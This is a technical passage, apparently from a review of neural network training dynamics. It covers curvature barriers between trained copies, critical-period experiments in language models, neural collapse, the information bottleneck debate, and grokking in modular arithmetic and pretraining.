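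Curvature can also keep copies apart after the error barrier between them has disappeared. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) repeated the copying experiment and calculated the ratio of the highest to the lowest value of both the loss and the sharpness along the line between the copies. The loss varied more along the line when the copies separated early. With later separation, the loss became nearly flat, but the sharpness still rose between the copies. The result held for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and for a much deeper network on CIFAR-100.

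To explain why this matters, Di Carlo and colleagues consider a valley with a perfectly level floor and walls that are steeper in some places than in others. The loss is ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the floor, x is the distance from the middle of it, and g(y) is the steepness of the walls. Noise from SGD keeps pushing the weights away from the middle. Averaged over this noise, the weights move along the floor as if it had a height of

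T ln g(y),

where T measures the strength of the noise and is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If the curvature doubles halfway between two solutions, the noise creates an effective hill of 0.69T, although the floor is level.

They tested this on curved low-loss paths between networks trained from different seeds. They placed a network partway along such a path, trained it with SGD and moved it back onto the path every 15 steps. It drifted towards the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly in that direction, and drifted faster with smaller batches or a higher learning rate. They did not repeat this test on the straight lines between copies, so the only evidence for a curvature barrier there is the rise in sharpness. Training may therefore be very unlikely to move from one network to another even when there is no error barrier between them.

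### Language models that learn a second language

People who start learning a second language in childhood usually learn it better than those who start later. Adults who stop hearing their first language rarely forget it entirely, though young children can. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked for both effects in GPT-2 (137 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million) models. The models learned English and either German or Finnish from 600 million tokens of each language. One schedule alternated between the two languages from the start, like a bilingual childhood. Another trained the model for six epochs on the first language and then six on the second.

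Models that started training on English late learned it at least as well as models trained on it from the start, whereas a critical period should have made them learn it less well. The models that started English late also forgot almost all of their first language once training on it stopped, unlike human adults. Constantinescu and colleagues then extended training to 48 epochs per language, to test whether a longer first stage would make the models less adaptable, and again found no critical period.

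Both human effects appeared when the researchers reduced the models' ability to change. After training on the first language, they added a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to it, as measured by Fisher information. The models then kept more of their first language and learned English worse. Keeping the first language at the level of a model that knew no other raised the loss on the second by about 1.5, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to less than a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Because the researchers imposed the penalty, the experiment shows what a loss of adaptability would do. The models trained without the penalty show that ordinary training did not cause such a loss.

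German has words, grammar and long-range structure of its own, and features that a model learns from it can be useful for English. This may be why the result differs from those on blurred images. Even training on Java code before English had only a small effect. On a test of English grammar, models that started with Java did better than most of those that started with another human language. Training on another language first may therefore be more like training on upside-down photographs, which also did no lasting harm. A closer counterpart to blurring would be to train first on text that lacks some of its usual structure, such as sentences with shuffled words, and then on normal text.

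### Seeds, perturbations and longer pretraining

*PolyPythias* compares its language models' task scores, representations and weight changes across seeds, and finds that most runs are similar. This similarity does not show that the runs reached connected solutions. Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers also had nearly equal accuracy across runs, but when copies of a network were trained separately from the start, the barriers between them were as high as possible.

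Kwok and colleagues measured barriers directly in language models during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task. Longer pretraining had made fine-tuning less sensitive to small changes in the weights in image classifiers, but it sometimes made it more sensitive in language models. The researchers fine-tuned BERT models on five tasks after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of these tasks, both about whether one text follows from another, the model with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also made OLMo, a model that predicts the next token, less stable in some cases when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

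Kwok and colleagues suggest that the BERT models had fitted their pretraining data too closely. These models had gone through the data about 100 times, far more than most language models do, so the explanation may not apply to others. In image classifiers, the barrier between two copies also grew with the distance between their weights, but in fine-tuned language models the barrier had little or no relation to that distance.

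Di Carlo and colleagues' results are a reason to measure curvature in language models too, because on their low-loss paths Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, responded more strongly to differences in curvature than plain SGD did. But their networks were all image classifiers, and the 2/η level comes from training on all the data at once, so neither result predicts how curvature should change in a language model. Hoogland and co-authors studied a small transformer with a different measure, the local learning coefficient, which can differ between two solutions with the same sharpness.

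Two fine-tuned copies can both be good at a task even when a barrier separates them. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) examines performance and finds that, beyond some point, more pretraining makes models adapt less well to new tasks. It calls this effect catastrophic overtraining and reports it in several models of different sizes and architectures. According to its theoretical analysis, the damage is worst when the new task is poorly aligned with pretraining, and may then be unavoidable even if limits are placed on how far fine-tuning can move the weights. The study leaves open how much the optimiser, pretraining data and training objective affect the severity of the damage.

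This conflicts with the language-learning experiments, in which eight times as much training on the first language did not prevent a model from learning English. The amount of later training may explain part of the difference. Constantinescu and colleagues trained their models on English for as long as on the first language, whereas fine-tuning is usually short compared with pretraining and gives the weights less time to change. The amount of later training cannot explain all of the difference, though, because 160 epochs of sharp images did not repair the classifiers that had started on blurred ones.

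## Late training of image classifiers: neural collapse

An image classifier often labels every training image correctly well before training ends. The loss is still above zero because the network does not yet give the correct classes a probability of 1, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how these late changes affect the last layer before the output and named the result neural collapse. It is unrelated to model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as a failure of generative models caused by training on their own output.

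Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from MNIST digits to ImageNet photographs. Every class in a dataset had the same number of training images. Training lasted 350 epochs, or 300 for ImageNet. They trained 480 networks with different learning rates and, for each of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, kept the one with the lowest final test error. They said the late phase began when training accuracy reached 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet), because mislabelled images can prevent a network from reaching 100%.

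### Four properties of the last layer

The last layer turns each image into a list of activations, h. The average of h over the training images of class c is the class mean, μ_c, and the average over all training images is the global mean, μ_G. Subtracting the global mean from a class mean gives a centred mean. The final weights contain one list, w_c, for each class, and the network picks the class with the highest value of w_c·h plus a constant. As training continued, Papyan and colleagues found that:

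1. the activations of images in the same class converged to their class mean;
2. the centred means became equally long and equally separated, with the largest angles possible;
3. each class's final weights came to point in the same direction as its centred mean;
4. the network came to pick whichever class mean was nearest to the image's activations.

The angle between the means follows from a short calculation. With classes of equal size, the centred means add up to zero. If there are C of them, each of length r, and every pair has the same cosine k, the squared length of their sum is Cr² + C(C − 1)r²k. Setting this to zero gives

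k = −1/(C − 1).

For 3 classes the cosine is −0.5, so the means point to the corners of a triangle, 120° apart. For 10 classes it is −0.11, an angle of about 96°, and for 1,000 classes the angle is barely more than 90°. This arrangement, called a simplex equiangular tight frame, needs a layer with at least C − 1 dimensions.

Any set of C centred vectors of equal length has an average pairwise cosine of −1/(C − 1), as Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, so that average is not evidence of this arrangement. Four arrows pointing north, south, east and west have an average cosine of −1/3, the value for four classes, but some pairs are 90° apart and others 180°. The evidence has to come from how much the cosine varies between pairs. Papyan and colleagues measured this and found that the cosines of all pairs approached −1/(C − 1).

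They also proved that if the first two properties hold exactly, the other two follow for the final weights that training tends towards. The fourth can be seen by writing out the squared distance from h to a class mean:

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(h − μ_G)·(μ_c − μ_G) + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖².

The first term is the same for every class, and the last term is too because the centred means have equal length. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest product in the middle term. The network computes these products once its last-layer weights align with the centred means.

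*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that neural collapse begins before training error reaches zero and continues gradually afterwards. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) repeated the experiments in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* and found that collapse was incomplete in some networks, such as VGG on CIFAR-10, where the variation within classes did not fall to a negligible level.

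### A model with free activations

The usual explanation ignores every layer except the last. The unconstrained features model treats the activations h_i of each training image i as numbers that an optimiser can set directly, instead of as the output of a network that reads the image. It minimises

(average of −log p_i) + (λ/2)(Σ‖w_c‖² + Σ‖h_i‖²),

where p_i is the probability given to the correct class and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights and activations.

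The first property is easy to derive. For any fixed set of final weights, the only property of the image that affects the part of this sum involving h_i is its class. That part is also bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, so all images of a class have the same best activations. The equal separation takes longer to prove, but it reflects the formula's symmetry between classes when all are the same size. Hui and colleagues list several theoretical papers that derive collapse from this or similar models.

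The assumption is plausible for a very large network that trains on the same images hundreds of times, since it can eventually give each image almost any representation. But the model contains no images, so it predicts that cars end up as far from trucks as from dogs. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) cites experiments on CIFAR images in which the representations still reflected relations between classes. If some classes have more images than others, the predicted arrangement is no longer symmetrical, and the similarities between classes depend on how frequent they are.

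### Collapse and accuracy on new images

Papyan and colleagues argued that collapse makes classifiers better. Between the start of the late phase and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 combinations, with a median gain over all 21 of 0.35 percentage points. It fell in the other three, including a 2.7-point drop for DenseNet on ImageNet. Fooling the networks also took larger changes to the images. These improvements coincided with collapse, but two tenfold cuts in the learning rate during each run may also have contributed.

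Hui and colleagues object that collapse was measured on training images, whereas generalisation concerns new ones. Full collapse on new images would require each one to land on the mean of its correct class. This requirement is unrealistically strong because the definition applies to training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as accurately as possible. They measured a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the variation within classes approached zero for training images but stayed well above zero for test images. When they increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, test images became more tightly grouped within their classes and training images less so.

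Collapse can also remove information that a later task needs. A network that maps every animal to one point, for example, cannot tell a cat from a frog. Hui and colleagues trained a network to separate pictures of animals from pictures of objects, then fine-tuned its checkpoints to tell apart eight kinds of animal and object. Checkpoints with more collapse reached lower accuracy on the second task. But they had also trained longer on the first, so the experiment does not separate the effect of collapse from that of long training.

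In a preliminary experiment on 1,000 digits using a network with three hidden layers, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first layer least. This reverses the bottom-up order that Raghu and co-authors reported, but both results can be true. Lower layers may reach their final form early and still keep images of the same class apart, while upper layers can continue to move those images closer together.

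### The claim that networks fit first and compress later

Three years before the work on neural collapse, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) proposed another account of late training in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They estimated the mutual information between each layer's activations and the input, and between those activations and the label. The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. They attributed this compression to the noise in SGD, which outweighs the average gradient once the error is small, and believed that compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit.

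Their main network was tiny, with hidden layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2 and a tanh function that keeps every activation between −1 and 1. It had 4,096 possible inputs, so they could run all of them through it. To calculate the information, they divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and treated activations in the same bin as identical.

The bins are a problem because the network has no noise. If all 4,096 inputs produce different activations, the layer contains the full 12 bits needed to identify the input, however close together those activations are. The estimate can fall only when different activations land in the same bin, and tanh makes this likely as weights grow. Suppose two inputs give a neuron weighted sums of 0.5 and 1. Its activations are 0.46 and 0.76, in different bins. If the weights grow fivefold, the sums become 2.5 and 5, and the activations become 0.987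 and 0.9999. Both are now in the top bin, so the inputs are treated as indistinguishable in the estimate. A ReLU neuron has no upper limit, so larger weights push its positive activations further apart.

In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) concluded that three claims do not hold in general: that training has the two phases, that compression causes good generalisation, and that SGD noise causes compression. Compression depended largely on the activation function, and *Information Theoretic Interpretation of Deep learning* (2018) likewise states that it is not evident in networks that use ReLU throughout. Saxe and colleagues also reproduced the original compression with gradient descent on the full training set, which has no sampling noise. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, their networks did compress that part, but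 while fitting the labels, not afterwards. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) still considers the estimates informative about training, but agrees that they cannot accurately measure compression in most noiseless networks.

Neural collapse is better supported than the claim about information because it is measured as a ratio of variances, which requires no bins, and it appears in standard ReLU networks. It does not support that claim, since activations can move very close together while remaining different. The compression-seeking phase of language models refers to a different quantity, the effective rank of the representations.

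### Why next-token prediction breaks the conditions

Collapse in its original form requires classes of equal size, no more classes than the layer's width plus one, a single correct label for each input, and training beyond zero error. Wu and Papyan point out that language models usually meet none of these conditions. The last layers of their models were 64 to 1,024 numbers wide, so even the widest had room for only 1,025 equally separated class means, while their set of children's stories had 29,233 token classes.

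Full collapse would not occur even in a layer of unlimited width, because a context can have more than one correct continuation. A comma is likely but not certain after "Once upon a time", and it might be almost certain after some other text. The last layer's activations determine the probabilities, so if every context that precedes a comma collapsed to the same activations, the model would have to give the comma the same probability after all of them, and its predictions would be worse.

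### Collapse in small language models

Wu and Papyan trained transformers with 1 to 12 layers on the stories for 1, 3 or 10 epochs, and compared 230 of them. Since equal angles were impossible, they also measured whether the means spread evenly over a sphere. To check whether any link with performance was just an effect of size, they trained 21 copies of one two-layer model for a single epoch each, with the data in different orders. The last column shows how much of the variation in validation loss among these copies each measure accounts for.

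| Property | In larger or longer-trained models | R² across 21 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Little variation within a token class | Improves strongly | 0.19 |
| Means equally long | Improves somewhat | 0.03 |
| Means at equal angles | Mixed | 0.22 |
| Means evenly spread over a sphere | Improves consistently | 0.49 |
| Final weights aligned with means | No consistent improvement | 0.32 |
| Alignment equally good for all tokens | Improves | 0.00 |
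| Predictions agree with the nearest mean | Improves | 0.49 |

Validation loss is most strongly linked to even spread and to agreement with the nearest mean. Its link to variation within a class is only just statistically significant (p = 0.0485), which means little when there are seven tests. These results don't settle the dispute over generalisation either. A model that has seen its training text only once has had little chance to memorise it, so its loss on new text mostly reflects how well it has learned.

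The improvement in the first row also depends on an unusual measure. The standard measure divides the variance within two classes by the squared distance between their means. Wu and Papyan divided by the squared distance a second time, to give more weight to pairs that are easily confused. Doubling every activation leaves the standard measure unchanged but cuts theirs to a quarter, and they report that the class means had larger norms in wider and longer-trained models. Some of the apparent collapse may therefore come from this increase in scale. Abrahao found that the same extra division had produced a false trend of two orders of magnitude in an earlier version of his study.

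### Where the variation goes in larger models

Abrahao avoided the problem by dividing the total variance into shares, which don't depend on scale. Abrahao ran 14 language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on Wikipedia text. For each common token, Abrahao collected the next-to-last layer's activations at every position where that token came next, then grouped tokens with similar mean activations into ten categories. Differences between contexts that preceded the same token made up 79% to 91% of the variance in 13 of the models, and 69% in GPT-2 XL. Under full collapse, this share would be zero. It was 83% in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and 89% in the largest tested, with 6.9 billion, so there is no sign that larger models come closer to collapse.

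Abrahao argues that this variation stores information about the context and is not collapse left unfinished. For a category of two tokens, the paper proves that

D ≥ 16q(1 − q)I / R²,

where D is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, q is the average probability of the first token, I is how much the context reveals about which token comes next, and R is the largest allowed distance between the two tokens' final weights. With q = 0.5, R = 2 and I = 0.5, D cannot be less than 0.5. A tighter form of the inequality held for all 286 pairs of tokens that Abrahao tested, but the typical value was 21 times the minimum. The theorem therefore explains why the variation can't vanish better than it explains why there is so much of it. It also concerns the spread within a category, most of which comes from contexts of the same token, and its extension to larger categories is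 a conjecture.

In Pythia, the share of variance between categories started at about 3%, jumped between steps 32 and 64, and peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps. The peak came around the time when Belrose and co-authors found Pythia's predictions closest to simple token frequencies. The share then fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000, and in four of the six model sizes it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. The 1-billion-parameter model showed no such rise, and Abrahao does not know why.

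Abrahao set four criteria for a match before repeating the measurement on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, and the results met three of them. The share of variation between categories rose from 0.2% to 20% after a billion tokens, fell to 8% at 21 billion and recovered to 12% at 1.3 trillion. The ratio of variation within categories to the distance between them was lowest early and rose later, as in Pythia, but it rose by less than the fourth criterion required.

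Late training on artificial languages can look much more like late training of an image classifier. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on 800 inputs, each combining an identifying number, a shade of a colour and a variant of a shape. Each input had exactly one correct label out of eight, such as "red circle", and the labels did not indicate that red circles and red squares share a colour. Even so, by epoch 30 the largest model had grouped inputs by shared colour and shape. By epoch 10,000 this grouping had weakened, and the eight labels were moving towards equal separation. An early grouping also formed and later weakened in two other, more complicated languages.

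Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the same would happen in a model that trains mostly on fresh text, as real language models do. The width of the layers may matter too. In their third language, which had 16 labels, models with layers 8 or 16 units wide kept more of the early grouping than those with wider layers.

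## Grokking: sudden generalisation after gradual internal change

Grokking, like neural collapse, happens late in training, but it changes accuracy on new examples far more. The network fits its training data but does no better than chance on new examples for a long time, and then its accuracy on them rises to near perfect. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this in *Grokking* (2022), in small transformers learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round at a fixed value called the modulus, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 is 3.

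Power and colleagues listed every equation for an operation, such as division modulo 97. They trained a two-layer transformer on a random subset of the equations and tested it on the rest. They represented each number with an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn how the numbers relate from the equations alone.

Trained on half of the division table, the transformer got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps (about 110,000 epochs at 512 equations per step) to do as well on the held-out half. Between roughly steps 100 and 100,000, the loss on the held-out equations rose, which practitioners usually treat as a reason to stop training.

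The delay is longer when there is less training data. On a task of combining permutations of five objects, when networks trained on 25% to 30% of the table, each one-point drop in that percentage raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, generalising from 25% instead of 30% would take five to eight times as long. With much more data, accuracy on training and held-out equations rose at closer to the same time.

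### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network adds numbers. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch. Accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

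The trained network turns each number a into the waves cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. This places the 113 numbers around a circle, so the network can add two numbers by adding their angles. It uses two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

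A smaller modulus makes the calculation easy to follow by hand. For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With a frequency of 2, each unit is an angle of 2 × 360°/7, or about 102.9°.

1. The embedding, which turns symbols into lists of numbers, places 5 at 154.3° (after one full turn), with a cosine of −0.901 and a sine of 0.434. It places 4 at 51.4°, with a cosine of 0.623 and a sine of 0.782.
2. The attention heads and the block after them combine these values. The new cosine is (−0.901 × 0.623) − (0.434 × 0.782) = −0.901, and the new sine is (0.434 × 0.623) + (−0.901 × 0.782) = −0.434. These belong to an angle of 205.7°, which is where the number 2 sits.
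3. The output layer compares this angle with the angle of every possible answer and produces the scores in the first row below.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total for frequencies 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, but 5 and 6 score close to it. Adding a second frequency, which has different near misses, widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers, a single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

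Ablations provide the best evidence for this account. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the network's outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing almost everything else lowered it by 70%. That improvement would be hard to explain if the removed parts were doing useful work. Individual neurons also fit the account, since a single-frequency formula closely described 433 of the 512.

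### The circuit grows before accuracy jumps

Once they knew the circuit, Nanda and colleagues tracked its growth across checkpoints using two progress measures, quantities that improve smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour and are causally linked to it. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its outputs keep only the waves at the five key frequencies, so it measures how well the circuit would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only those waves are removed, so it measures how well the network could do by memorising. These measures divide training into three phases.

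| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary losses hardly move while the network shifts from memorised answers to the circuit. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, explains why the new circuit doesn't immediately help with unseen sums. The memorising part of the network still adds noise to the outputs, which obscures the circuit's answer until clean-up. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise finds, in two-layer networks, that weight decay removes the frequencies the network doesn't need.

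The jump happens during a single training run, so it differs from the possible phase transition that Bi and co-authors tested, which occurs as the share of sums used for training varies. These progress measures could not have been used to predict the jump, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when a jump will happen, and that their measures are specific to small networks on one task.

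### Weight decay and the size of the starting weights

The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell faster during clean-up. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay drives both phases, because the circuit can fit the data with smaller weights than memorisation requires. Their networks took much longer to generalise with less weight decay, and never did so without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that favours simpler solutions).

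Explicit weight decay is not always necessary, however. Power and colleagues left it out of their million-step run to show how late generalisation can come. They used random batches in most of their experiments and suggest that the resulting noise helps networks generalise. Nanda and colleagues instead used all the training data at every step. In Power and colleagues' other experiments, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data to generalise as those trained with most other changes.

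Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the norm of the weights. They trained networks while holding the norm at different fixed values. Above a certain norm, the networks could always fit the training data, but test loss was lowest near one particular norm, w_c, and higher on either side. A network that starts at a much larger norm, w₀, soon fits its training data, and then the gradient of the loss almost vanishes. If weight decay of strength γ is the only thing still moving the weights, the norm shrinks roughly as w₀e^(−γt) and reaches w_c after a time

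t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ.

If the norm starts at twice its best value, this takes about 0.7 units of time when γ is 1 and 23 when γ is 0.03. In a small artificial problem, the number of steps to generalise was inversely proportional to γ, as the formula predicts, while the number of steps to fit the training data did not depend on γ.

Networks learning modular arithmetic grok even from ordinary starting weights, because memorising makes the norm of their weights grow. The norm later falls below its starting value as the networks generalise. When Liu and colleagues held the norm at a small value throughout training, the delay before generalisation almost disappeared.

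### Evidence from images, reviews and molecules

Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce grokking on other data. When they cut the MNIST training set from 60,000 digits to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights, the network fitted its training digits long before it did well on new ones. A recurrent network with starting weights six times the usual size fitted 1,000 film reviews within 100 steps and began to generalise at about step 1,000, though without a sharp jump. For a network trained on 200 molecules with starting weights three times the usual size, test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000.

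None of these tasks showed such a delay with ordinary starting weights, and Liu and colleagues concede that enlarging the weights "seems a bit artificial". The jumps in accuracy were also smaller than in arithmetic. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much each task depends on good representations, which can raise accuracy from about 95% to 100% on digits, but from chance to 100% on modular sums. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), which uses the same changes to MNIST, counts a run as having generalised once it reaches 60% accuracy on new digits, instead of the paper's usual 95%.

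Even in modular arithmetic, grokking can depend on model size and the modulus. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds that the range of model sizes that reliably grok narrows as the modulus grows. For moduli of 193, 197 and 199, no tested size produced delayed generalisation in all ten seeds.

Delayed generalisation alone is also poor evidence that a circuit is forming. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without neurons. They suggest it may occur in any model where both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

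Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, looked for a similar delay in classifiers with ordinary starting weights. They tested these classifiers on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make the network misclassify them. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on these images began to rise only after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched accuracy on normal test images by step 200,000. They call this delayed robustness. They also observed it in other convolutional networks and in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, where they altered the token embeddings.

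Humayun and colleagues followed the change inside the network by measuring its local complexity around each image. A ReLU neuron switches on or off at a boundary, and between these boundaries the network is linear. They ran 50 points near each image through the network and counted the neurons that were on for some points and off for others. In most cases the count fell early in training, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, the boundaries moved away from the images and gathered where the network switches from one class to another. The second fall always began before the network became robust, but they don't know why this fall comes so late.

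These classifiers had ordinary starting weights, but they lacked batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers that rescales activations. When Humayun and colleagues added it, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. Their title's claim that deep networks "always grok" is therefore too strong for typical networks.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to the pretraining of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Robustness to altered token embeddings rose along with massive activations, a handful of activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. When the researchers set the six largest to zero, local complexity rose, and the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 6.6% to 1.0%. Setting six random activations to zero made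 little difference. But even in the intact model, the attack changed more than 90% of predictions, so the robustness that appears late in classifier training is weak here.

### Different routes through training

Nanda and colleagues had to understand the circuit before they could measure its growth. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, instead recorded 14 general statistics of the weights, such as their norm and variance, and used a hidden Markov model to divide training into stages. They assumed that a run is in one of a few hidden states at every checkpoint, that each state has typical values for the statistics, and that the next state depends only on the current one. They trained with 40 random seeds for each task and mapped the routes the runs took between states.

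On modular addition, two runs went directly from the first state to the low-loss state and reached 90% accuracy on held-out sums after an average of 1,810 epochs. Another 34 passed through an intermediate state and averaged 2,950 epochs. The remaining four left the first state by another route and averaged 5,450. After memorisation, the weight norm fell moderately in the fastest runs, and by less or more than that in the slower ones. This is consistent with the idea of a best norm, although two fast runs are weak evidence.

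Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it tend to generalise later. The proportion of time spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in when the modular-addition runs generalised. That figure probably overstates how informative the states are, because a run that generalises late necessarily spends longer in the earlier states.

In image classification, all 40 runs of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 took the same route through training. The training set-up mattered more than the task, however. Without batch normalisation and shortcut connections, the runs split into a fast group and a slow one. Models trained on modular addition converged about 30 times faster with layer normalisation (a similar rescaling common in transformers) and smaller batches, and every run took the same route. Grokking, and the differences between seeds that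 came with it, therefore depended on training choices that most practitioners would not make.

Hu and colleagues also applied the method to masked language modelling, in which a model fills in hidden words, but they analysed detours and convergence times only for the algorithmic and image tasks. Their analysis therefore doesn't show whether a language model trains by a slower route with some random seeds than with others. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* illustrates the method on one modular-addition run. The hidden Markov model, given only weight statistics and not losses, found three stages that roughly matched memorisation, generalisation and convergence.

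### Claims of grokking in pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report grokking in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, although language models usually train on each text only about once. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers sampled ten checkpoints at equal intervals and looked at mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. For each subject, they:

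1. measured the loss on 10,000 passages from the training data, and counted a passage as memorised from the checkpoint where its loss became low and stayed close to its final value;
2. briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, and tested it on benchmark questions;
3. grouped the passages by when the model memorised them and the questions by when its answers became consistently correct, then paired groups with similar content.

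Accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the paired passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages that the model memorised later. Li and colleagues call this local grokking, because different groups of data go through it at different times. During the delay, similar passages increasingly took the same route through the experts. Across checkpoints, the similarity of these routes had correlations above 0.92 with benchmark accuracy. But these correlations used at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

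The bigger problem is that "memorised" may be the wrong word for a passage whose loss has levelled off. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, with nearly single-pass training, this can happen before the model has trained on the passage. A low loss on an unseen passage is already generalisation in Power and colleagues' sense, so the delay may separate two kinds of generalisation, first to new text and later to benchmark questions. The jumps also come partly from the grouping, because a group of questions that the model starts to answer consistently at one checkpoint will show a rise in accuracy there.

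Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise two further objections in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. The fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delay, and the definition of grokking depends on training loss with no held-out set for comparison. Their study uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and counts a model as right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains the error and the words needed to recognise it. They classed the pair as exposed if that phrase occurred word for word in the training text, and as unexposed if it did not.

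The experiments used models with 35 million to 130 million parameters, trained for 2,000 steps. The main model, with 60 million parameters, reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs before it did on unexposed pairs for five of the six types of grammatical contrast that met the selection criteria. In at least two of three seeds, the gap was larger than random splits of the same sizes would explain. The sixth type showed no delay.

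This comparison is closer to the original definition, but the two groups may differ in more than exposure. Phrases in the training text probably contain more common words than the others, and the random splits do not control for word frequency. A pair also counts as exposed even if its phrase first appears after the model has learned to judge it correctly. The delays are also short. With checkpoints every 100 steps in a 2,000-step run, the model could take at most 20 times as long to learn unexposed pairs as exposed ones, whereas division modulo 97 took about 1,000 times as long to generalise as to fit.

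To confirm grokking in pretraining, researchers would have to decide at random which examples a model sees. They could invent a grammatical rule, write many examples of it, insert a random half repeatedly into the pretraining text and withhold the rest. If the model grokked the rule, it would soon predict the inserted examples well but stay near chance on the withheld ones for much longer, then improve on those while its loss on the inserted ones barely changed. If it improved on both sets together, it would have learned the rule without grokking. Researchers would have to test the pretrained checkpoints without fine-tuning and repeat the experiment with several seeds. To show that the internal change also matches the one in modular addition, they would need an internal measure that improves before performance on the withheld examples jumps, and evidence that ablating what it tracks removes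 the ability.

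## A toy autoencoder: phase transitions in how features are stored

Nanda and co-authors had to work out what the modular-addition circuit was before they could track it, but researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient λ for any network at any checkpoint without first understanding how the network works. Chen and colleagues tested whether λ reflects real changes inside a network, using a model small enough to show its weights in a simple drawing.

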